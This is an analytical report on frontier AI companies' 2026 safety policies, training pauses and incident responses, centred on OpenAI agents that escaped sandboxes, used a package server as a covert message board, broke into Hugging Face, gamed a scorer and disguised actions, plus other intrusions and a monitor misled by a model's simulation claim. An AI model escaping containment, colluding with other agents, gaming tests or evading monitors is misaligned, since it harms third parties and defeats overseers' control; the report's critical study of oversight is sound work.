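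Even so, Habryka did not think Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would. He called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he thought the company should still be accountable for having made it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. He objects to the idea that loosening a commitment is dishonourable in itself, and says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy if he had expected people to see it that way.

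### Escape clauses

The old policy always gave Anthropic two ways to avoid its commitments. The company could revise the text, although Karnofsky says that version 3.0 took him about a year of effort. It could also relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. The first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but required Anthropic to then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

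ARC Evals had recommended an escape clause with stricter terms in 2023. A company that used it was first supposed to try every other way of reducing the danger from its rivals, and then to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. Anthropic started from strong safeguards under the old policy and could weaken them if its competitors were lax. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors are strict or it has a clear lead.

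OpenAI's competitor clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model. This makes it narrower than the clause in the second version of Anthropic's policy, which would have let Anthropic act while a rival was still approaching the threshold.

Neither company appears to have announced that it was using its clause. When OpenAI released Astra, it claimed its safeguards were sufficient and did not argue that a rival had gone first. Karnofsky considered keeping the old RSP until Anthropic needed the escape clause, but decided against it. He expected that using the clause would alarm nobody, and that other companies would learn they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

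### What the companies stopped in 2026

Until June, Anthropic held back general access to its Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The July incidents then led both companies to interrupt work on unreleased models.

Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. By 18 August it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

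Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it named the incident in its statement as one reason for the urgency.

Anthropic disclosed its summer pause at the end of August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped some training of unreleased models after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that product teams stopped developing new features (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Each team had to meet security criteria before its members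 could return to their old jobs.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The company ended the run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

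On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for the company's next generation of models. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that companies had to slow down enough to proceed safely. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026).

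| What stopped | Length | Stated reason | Did a framework clause require it? | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General access to Anthropic's Mythos-class models | Until June | The models' hacking ability | No, the RSP has no threshold for hacking | Yes |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | To secure research environments and extend monitoring | In part, because Astra might be Critical | Yes |
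| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August | To gather more evidence of alignment first | Arguably, because the run was for future versions of Astra | Yes |
| Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks in July and August for the training | Unauthorised actions by Claude | No | Yes for the training, unclear for the evaluations |
| Other training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models | From September, until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards | An agent evaded its internet restrictions | Possibly, under the duty to minimise risk during development | Unclear |
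| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Possibly, under the general test for releases | Unclear |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, with a hold on general releases | At least six weeks for the pretraining, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment | No | No, as of 3 December |

These stops were real but limited. Axios wrote of the summer pauses that "neither is stopping", and Anthropic's current models stayed available throughout the latest delay, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Because training schedules are private, outsiders also have to rely on the companies' own accounts for much of what they gave up by pausing. When OpenAI said on 7 August that it was slowing work on Astra, it had not made the model's release date clear, according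 to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026), so nobody outside the company can calculate how much later the model came out as a result.

### Did the clauses make a difference?

In August, OpenAI paused some work after it began to suspect that Astra was Critical. This is the best evidence that a clause in a safety policy has bound a company. But OpenAI never stopped developing Astra entirely, and it had begun restricting its research clusters in July, before it had this suspicion.

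The threshold still had some effect, because the suspicion led OpenAI to extend its monitoring to all of Astra's use of tools.

The September stops are harder to classify. The framework's general test for releases arguably required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI decides whether a model passes that test. When a rule requires a company to hold back a model it considers too risky, an outsider can hardly tell whether the company is obeying the rule or using its own judgment.

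There is less doubt about Anthropic, which paused even though its policy no longer had a general pause clause. The old clause might not have applied to the summer pause anyway. Williams and Freund note that hacking was never a formal risk category in the RSP, only an ability that Anthropic was still assessing, and version 3.0 removed even that reference. Anthropic's policy had therefore never set a threshold for the danger that interrupted the most work in 2026.

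The November delay is closer to what the original promise described. Anthropic decided that its security and alignment were not good enough for the next generation of models, and put off training until they improved. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He presents the delay as the result of a recent decision to demand a higher standard. Nine months after withdrawing its promise, Anthropic did roughly what the promise would have required, but by a standard it had chosen shortly before.

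In February Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or significantly slow down on its own "on the basis of this sort of policy". He may have been right, since the policy did not require the November delay. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to go ahead almost regardless of the risk, and promised to admit his mistake if it ever paused for an extended period at serious cost. A six-week delay may well be costly, but it is hard to call it extended when Karnofsky thought meeting the old security standard might have taken years.

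The record of 2026 suggests that a company can stop without a pause clause, and that having one does not determine how much it will stop. Pause clauses still matter, especially when a company's leaders would prefer to continue, but the public record of 2026 contains no clear example of that. OpenAI's leaders had just seen their own agents attack another company, and Anthropic's leaders chose the November delay themselves. Leaders who choose to stop can also choose when to start again, and none of these decisions would bind their successors, or the same leaders under greater commercial pressure.

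Amodei now wants the law to govern part of this decision. According to Mathur, his proposals would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, and would let regulators block training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. This fits Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 better than a voluntary promise does, because if a company cannot safely pause alone, it needs a rule that also applies to its competitors.

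### A promise that never came due

Whether Anthropic kept its original promise depends on how one reads it. Read literally, the promise was kept, since Anthropic does not appear to have continued past the point where the old text required it to stop. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and withdrew the promise before it reached the higher levels. Someone who took the promise as an assurance about what would happen at those levels would consider the withdrawal itself a breach.

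Neither reading shows what Anthropic would have done if the condition had arisen while the promise was in force. Once a company has withdrawn a promise, later events can't show whether the company would have kept it. Hubinger once thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. Mowshowitz reported that by April 2026 the market's probability was about zero.

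The promise did not last until the point when Anthropic expected to need it. The company's leaders thought their models might well reach the higher levels within two years, but the company changed the policy before any model had reached them.

For a few months, outsiders could still have checked roughly whether the old promise would have required a pause. Version 3.0's definition of a highly capable model came from the old policy, where it marked the point at which Anthropic would need much stronger security. If Anthropic had announced that a model met that definition, a reader could have compared Anthropic's security with the old requirement. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in July, which makes this check harder.

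## What did the Hugging Face intrusion test at OpenAI?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the fullest test so far of how an AI company responds to an incident. Almost everything the public knows about the decisions OpenAI's staff made comes from the technical report the company published on 26 August, which ends with a table of events timed to the minute.

The incident began in OpenAI's research environment, where agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the open internet and, for most tasks, apart from one another. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, the server that supplied their software packages. Nobody at OpenAI had planned for them to use it this way. Agents later reached the internet through the same server.

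### Three chances to stop

OpenAI's staff had three good chances to intervene before the breach. The first came around 26 May, when agents reached the internet through the server. At about that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found agents online when they should not have been. OpenAI does not explain what the team did about it.

Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated project wrote data to Hugging Face using credentials that people had left exposed online. This was an incident rather than a near miss, because the agents used other people's accounts without permission. It happened 46 days before the July breach, which involved the same outside company. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the two, and it does not say whether anyone noticed the May activity at the time.

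The second chance came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well models can attack software, and worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but the staff may have been used to such alarms, since a test of hacking skill produces suspicious activity even when it goes as planned.

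On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had crashed the server, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it. The next day OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet.

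The repair was quick, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. On-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in use in May. OpenAI therefore had the information it needed to keep the evaluations switched off, but nobody had passed it on to those leaders.

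Rebuilding the server also could not undo what the models had learned. The research prototype that carried out most of the attack had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing systems outside their task, and that both this probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the prototype. The agents that returned on 7 July may therefore have been better at finding ways out than those that had started in May. If OpenAI had acted on the first warning, it might have produced a different model as well as a safer server.

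OpenAI had reacted differently to another model. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI therefore already knew how to stop a model because of strange behaviour.

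In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could" and lists weak escalation of the early warnings among the causes. "Should" fits the evidence better, because responders established on 27 June, without the benefit of hindsight, that agents had found a forbidden way to communicate.

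### From the breach to the disclosure

The days in this table count from 11 July, when agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's internal systems.

| Date | What happened | Days from the first breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees forbidden communication and internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | On-call staff investigate an alert and let the evaluation run on | 14 before |
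| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over the server | 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations | 4 before |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 to 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 after |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
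| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 after |

Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it on its own systems before OpenAI knew of any connection. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, which described an attack by AI agents but listed the model behind them as "still not known". The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

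By 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and that day's alert had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Some of the agents ran on a different unreleased model from the same family as Astra. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

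OpenAI wrote in its July disclosure that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on 19 July, but it gives the company too much credit for how it learned about the breach. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, the 19 July alert would not have been triggered, and Hugging Face might have had to make the connection itself.

OpenAI was also slow to stop the evaluation on 19 July. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

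Once OpenAI had made the connection, it moved much faster, informing Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. Withdrawing the prototype and related models took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

The public learned about the missed warnings last. OpenAI did not mention them in its first notice, on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the message board at the Black Hat security conference in August. OpenAI described the decision of 27 June in its technical report, 36 days after the first notice. Hugging Face had published its own 23-page post-mortem, with contributions from OpenAI, by 29 July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI needed longer because it had far more to reconstruct, but for those five weeks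 the public debate treated the attack as a surprise, although several alarms had preceded it.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour on its premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these experiments.

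By the afternoon of 11 July, the 700 made up the vast majority of the agents then using the board. Others may have finished their runs earlier, so these figures do not show that the other 500 refused.

OpenAI quotes several agents that called the attack unethical and left, and a few tried to obstruct the transfer of private data. Others recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as permission. The models' safety training had some effect, but a company could not rely on it to stop agents that could persuade one another to take part.

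OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that it seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had discovered a general way to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. Securing the answers better would not have removed this motive.

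Broken test questions made the problem worse. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible. OpenAI found that they made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The prototype had been trained to be persistent, and agents that worked for longer were more likely to find the board.

The investigators focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine the earlier events in training, how OpenAI had responded, its own investigation or its planned repairs, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI had hired, helped validate key findings, but no independent investigator appears to have published a check of the decisions made in late May, on 27 June or on 7 July.

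The outside report suggests that no decision by OpenAI ended the attack. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs terminated on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why so many stopped then.

### Which commitments applied?

OpenAI had two sets of commitments in force, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. The evaluation that went wrong was part of how it carries out the Preparedness Framework. To judge whether a model is dangerous, OpenAI has to find out the most the model can do, so it ran ExploitGym without the filters that normally block hacking.

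The Preparedness Framework's main safeguards against misuse apply when OpenAI releases a model. These safeguards were in place for customers who used GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the agents in the test, where the release rules did not require them. The framework focused more on what people might do with a model after the evaluation than on what the model might do during it.

The duty to have safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use was more relevant to the problem. OpenAI and its critics had already disputed whether it applied to GPT-5.3-Codex. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used the prototype, but the evaluations involved tens of thousands of agents across several models, and agents can do damage however few people launch them. If scale is measured by the number of agents rather than users, the duty probably applied, assuming that the prototype was at least High. It would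 then be hard to argue that OpenAI met the duty, because its system for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

The Frontier Governance Framework fits the event better because its loss-of-control risks include a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user". However, its processes for assessing and reducing risk apply mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They cover internally deployed models only "in some cases", where the danger comes from a model getting around oversight. Sol was on sale, so it was covered. The prototype did most of the damage, but it was covered only if OpenAI counted it among the internal cases, which the framework does not list.

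The framework's incident section refers to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which has a broader scope. Assuming these provisions covered the prototype, OpenAI's record is mixed.

| What the Frontier Governance Framework provides | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run models in sandboxes, with restricted network access by default | Used sandboxes and restricted access, but agents got out | Complied, but the safeguard failed |
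| Detect and triage possible incidents | Investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July | Met in form, with a poor judgment in June |
| Notify the appropriate internal teams | Left response leaders unaware of the message board on 5 July | Apparently not met |
| Contain incidents "if necessary" | Let the evaluation continue in June, took the server offline in July, stopped the evaluation on 19 July | Partly met, and late |
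| Address root causes after an investigation | Fixed the known flaws and resumed within two days | Not met before the breach |
| Consider whether to inform outsiders | Told JFrog on 6 July and Hugging Face on 20 July | Met once OpenAI understood what had happened |

It would still be difficult to prove a breach of the framework, because it only requires staff to investigate, escalate and fix possible incidents "as appropriate". It sets no time limit and lists no event after which they must stop a run. The on-call staff who let the evaluation continue may have followed the response plan exactly. If they did, the plan was inadequate. OpenAI's later decision to add a protocol for misaligned models also suggests this.

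### Would OpenAI's other safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI makes two claims about safeguards that were not running in July. The first is that the protections in its commercial products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Its three pieces of evidence for this all come from tests it ran itself after the incident.

OpenAI found that its product filters would have flagged the models' output in ExploitGym. Because the task in that evaluation is to attack software, such filters would presumably also flag an agent that was following its instructions. They can keep a customer from starting an attack, but they are of little use in a test of hacking skill because they would block the test itself.

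OpenAI also reran the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. In these experiments, which OpenAI calls preliminary, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 agents in the attack would still leave seven. A few agents can matter a great deal when they can recruit others, and a single agent set up the main message board.

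The third piece of evidence is about auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company does not say how many runs it tested or how often the reviewer flags harmless actions.

Together, these results are a reason to think that an ordinary customer's copy of Sol was much less likely to behave as the agents did in July. They are a weak defense of OpenAI's research practice, because the company had chosen to run its most capable models without these safeguards.

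The second claim matters more for the future. OpenAI now uses chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an AI system checks another model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI claims the monitoring system it had in late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the breach.

That may well be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring during its investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. Detecting those events afterwards is easier than detecting an unfamiliar trick, and OpenAI has published no false-alarm rate for the improved monitoring. The stated margin of "more than a day" is also less impressive than it first appears, because agents had regained internet access just over three days before they first got data out of Hugging Face. Either OpenAI was being cautious about the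 margin, or the alert would have come well after the agents had got out.

It is also unclear what would have been visible to the monitor. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its monitors. Both findings can be correct if those logs are a different record from the transcripts, but neither report confirms this.

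The more serious objection is that people received an alert 14 days before the breach and decided to let the evaluation continue. A page one day before the breach would have helped only if the person who answered it made a different decision. Whether better monitoring would have prevented the intrusion therefore depends on the rules for how staff respond to alerts.

### The repairs

OpenAI changed those rules as well as the monitoring. It made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, in addition to the wider requirement for Astra. This monitoring has an overhead of roughly 20 per cent.

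The repairs included the two 30-minute targets, one for alerting staff and one for pausing the work after the most severe alerts, unless the alarm proves false. The most severe alerts, which cover events such as a model crossing a critical security boundary, reach staff at any hour. The evaluation continued on 27 June because nobody saw a need to stop it, but under the new rule it would stop unless somebody could show that continuing was safe.

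If both targets are met, the activity stops about an hour after the monitor notices it. This would probably have been fast enough in July, when the agents took up to 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to wide administrative control. But the hour does not include the time the monitor takes to notice the activity, and a pause is required only if the alert is rated high enough.

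OpenAI also removed the Artifactory server from the research environment and began putting dangerous work behind two independent layers of network isolation, so that a single flaw would not give access to the internet. It is building tools that can halt a whole type of evaluation at once. Its response plan will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. In training, OpenAI now uses more graders that reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. This addresses the impossible questions that had led many agents to the message board.

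### The incident of 20 September

Twenty-five days after OpenAI described these repairs, an agent tested several of them. During a training run, it was looking for information about a person who had written a blog post, and was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to a public chatbot outside OpenAI. After a successful trial question, it sent 18 more, including four that asked how to reach the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives the fullest account, drawing on a report by OpenAI.

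The isolation failed this test. OpenAI had prepared a safety case for the run, but Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". In August OpenAI had written that a capable group of agents might find any single misconfiguration, and that its defences should not depend on one control. In this run, a single gap still let the agent reach the internet. The company added blocks at two independent layers only afterwards, and either would have stopped the agent. The August plan was still in progress, so this layer of protection may not have reached that environment yet. If so, OpenAI had resumed risky training before it finished the repairs meant to make it safe.

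The monitoring worked better. It raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, which did not happen for many of the agents' actions in May and June. But OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and it didn't. Staff were unsure whether they should stop it themselves. According to Business Standard, someone stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

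That is five times the 30 minutes allowed for the most severe alerts. An agent that was supposed to be offline had reached the internet, which is hard to describe as anything other than crossing a security boundary. OpenAI might still answer that this alert did not belong in the most severe category, since the agent had used a public service and does not appear to have broken into another company's systems. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) goes slightly too far in calling the missed automatic stop a failed kill switch, because a person could still end the run and did. The confusion among the staff is more worrying than the software fault, since OpenAI had promised in August to make clear who could stop a run and when, and this had also been the weak point on 27 June.

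The response was still much better than in the early summer. Staff stopped the run within hours of the alert, and OpenAI then paused other work on its most capable models and made the episode public within a week. It also decided not to resume training that model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. By contrast, after the first warning in May, OpenAI had continued training the prototype that later attacked Hugging Face.

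## How quickly were the other incidents of 2026 found and disclosed?

Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack, but the Australian government did not notice when an OpenAI agent got into a health statistics portal in June. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice either. When the victim does not notice an intrusion, it becomes known only if the developer, or whoever is running the test, finds and reports it.

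Two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January.

OpenAI searched its old records too, and found the Australian case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in parliament. The portal held statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI (2026) also reported two cases in tests that other organisations were running. One was at Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, and the other was at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models.

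Two more disclosures followed in September. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had turned a wiki site into a message board for sharing tips on cheating in their tests. OpenAI then said it had notified dozens of organisations about its models' behaviour online, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* (2026). In May, Google's Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test, according to bzh.life (2026), a Ukrainian news site.

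| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public told | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, searching records | August | Unknown | September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: three models, three organisations | From April | Anthropic, searching records | 23 to 24 July | 27 July (two of the three reached) | 30 July | Anthropic |
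| Google: Gemini, three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | bzh.life |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, searching records | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Information Age |
| OpenAI: test at Irregular | Unknown | Irregular | 29 July | Unknown | 4 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: test at AISI | From 25 July | AISI, on 28 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | Unknown | 4 August | OpenAI |
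| OpenAI: wiki used as a message board | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 7 September | Fortune |
| OpenAI: dozens of other organisations | Unknown | OpenAI, searching records | Unknown | On a rolling basis | 25 September | MeriTalk |

An incident with a Meta model became public on 5 August, but a disclosure date alone doesn't show whether a company was quick.

The table mainly shows how long it took someone to notice each incident and how long the developer then waited before telling anyone. The two delays have different causes, and the first was usually much longer.

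### Found in old records

It is unclear who noticed the Google and wiki cases. In the other cases in the table, no developer detected its own model's actions as they happened. Later searches of records identified all four of Anthropic's cases, the Australian case, and the dozens of organisations that OpenAI notified. Irregular and AISI noticed the incidents in their own tests. Unlike Hugging Face, no affected party in these cases raised the alarm.

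Some of the discoveries also led to others. OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic's search, and the attack also led OpenAI to review past activity, which is how it found the Medicare case. On 27 July, Anthropic alerted Irregular to the problem in its test environment. This may have prompted the search that led Irregular to tell OpenAI about its case on 29 July. Without the Hugging Face attack, most of these cases might still be unnoticed in the records.

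Each of Anthropic's runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so there had been time to notice the incidents. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software library. The library's own security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 outside computers had run it. Anthropic learned of this only from its search in July.

For that search, Anthropic used an AI agent to review 141,006 test runs, and the agent missed a group of transcripts that also showed internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting files for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently. By then, the January case had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

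Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The company found no other case as serious as the four it already knew about.

This is fairly good evidence that nothing comparable remains in those records. But Claude did the reviewing, and Anthropic has found that a model's mistaken reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic also tested its newer monitors on the old incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught the incidents reliably. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation.

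### Australia's wait

Anthropic contacted the organisations within three days of learning about its first three cases and told the public three days after that. OpenAI published the Irregular case six days after hearing of it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had told the victim on the day it made the connection.

Australia waited much longer to be notified. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, and the company sent its notice on 10 September, 29 days later. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI later conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

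The concession was right. Although OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, it had already picked out this one by 12 August, and the agent had got in through a flaw in the portal. Services Australia, the agency responsible, confirmed on 15 September that a vulnerability existed. The agency did not know about the flaw during the month OpenAI spent validating its facts. By contrast, in July OpenAI had warned JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory within a day.

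OpenAI emailed the notice to an address where Services Australia takes security tips from the public. The address is a reasonable place to report a software flaw, but a poor one for telling a government that OpenAI's agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI also had a better opportunity to tell the government, since Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (2026).

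The government also added delays. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it, and Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

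The agent did little damage. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) reported that it had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records. Marles called the impact "relatively minor". But OpenAI took a month to report the breach, which gives little reassurance about how it would handle an embarrassing one.

### When someone else runs the test

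Irregular built the tests in which all four of Anthropic's cases and one of OpenAI's occurred. The tests should have had no internet connection, and the models were told there was none. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says neither company knew the connection was open. In one of Anthropic's cases and in the OpenAI case, the exercise's invented target happened to share its name with a real website.

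A fault at one supplier therefore led to intrusions by models from at least two developers. Safety frameworks are poorly suited to this kind of problem because each company writes its own and makes promises only about its own conduct. The frameworks also help create the risk, because the capability tests they call for run with some safeguards off, often in an environment built by an outside specialist.

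In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to monitoring for possible incidents "discovered by both internal and external actors", which could cover a warning from a contractor. But the channels it lists include employees, users, regulators and the press, and leave out the firms that test its models. Only a contract, not a company's framework, can oblige a contractor to watch its own tests.

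The AISI case went differently, although the risk was arguably greater. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It told them which systems were off limits, but not how they could use the rest of the internet. AISI counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions.

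AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. This is the fastest known detection in the table. Anthropic concedes that live monitoring of its test logs would have helped it find its own problem sooner, and AISI's experience suggests that such monitoring was feasible. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI.

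Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI has also promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on isolation, monitoring, when to stop a test, and who informs whom after an incident. These arrangements may do more to prevent a repeat than changing the frameworks would, but outsiders can seldom read such contracts.

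### Security breach or misbehaviour?

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security breach, put it through its usual incident procedure and promptly disclosed it. The company instead considered the wiki activity another example of the misalignment it had already described in its research.

How soon the public heard about an incident could therefore depend on how OpenAI had classified it. The EU's code of practice has a similar gap. It sets reporting deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for other serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well.

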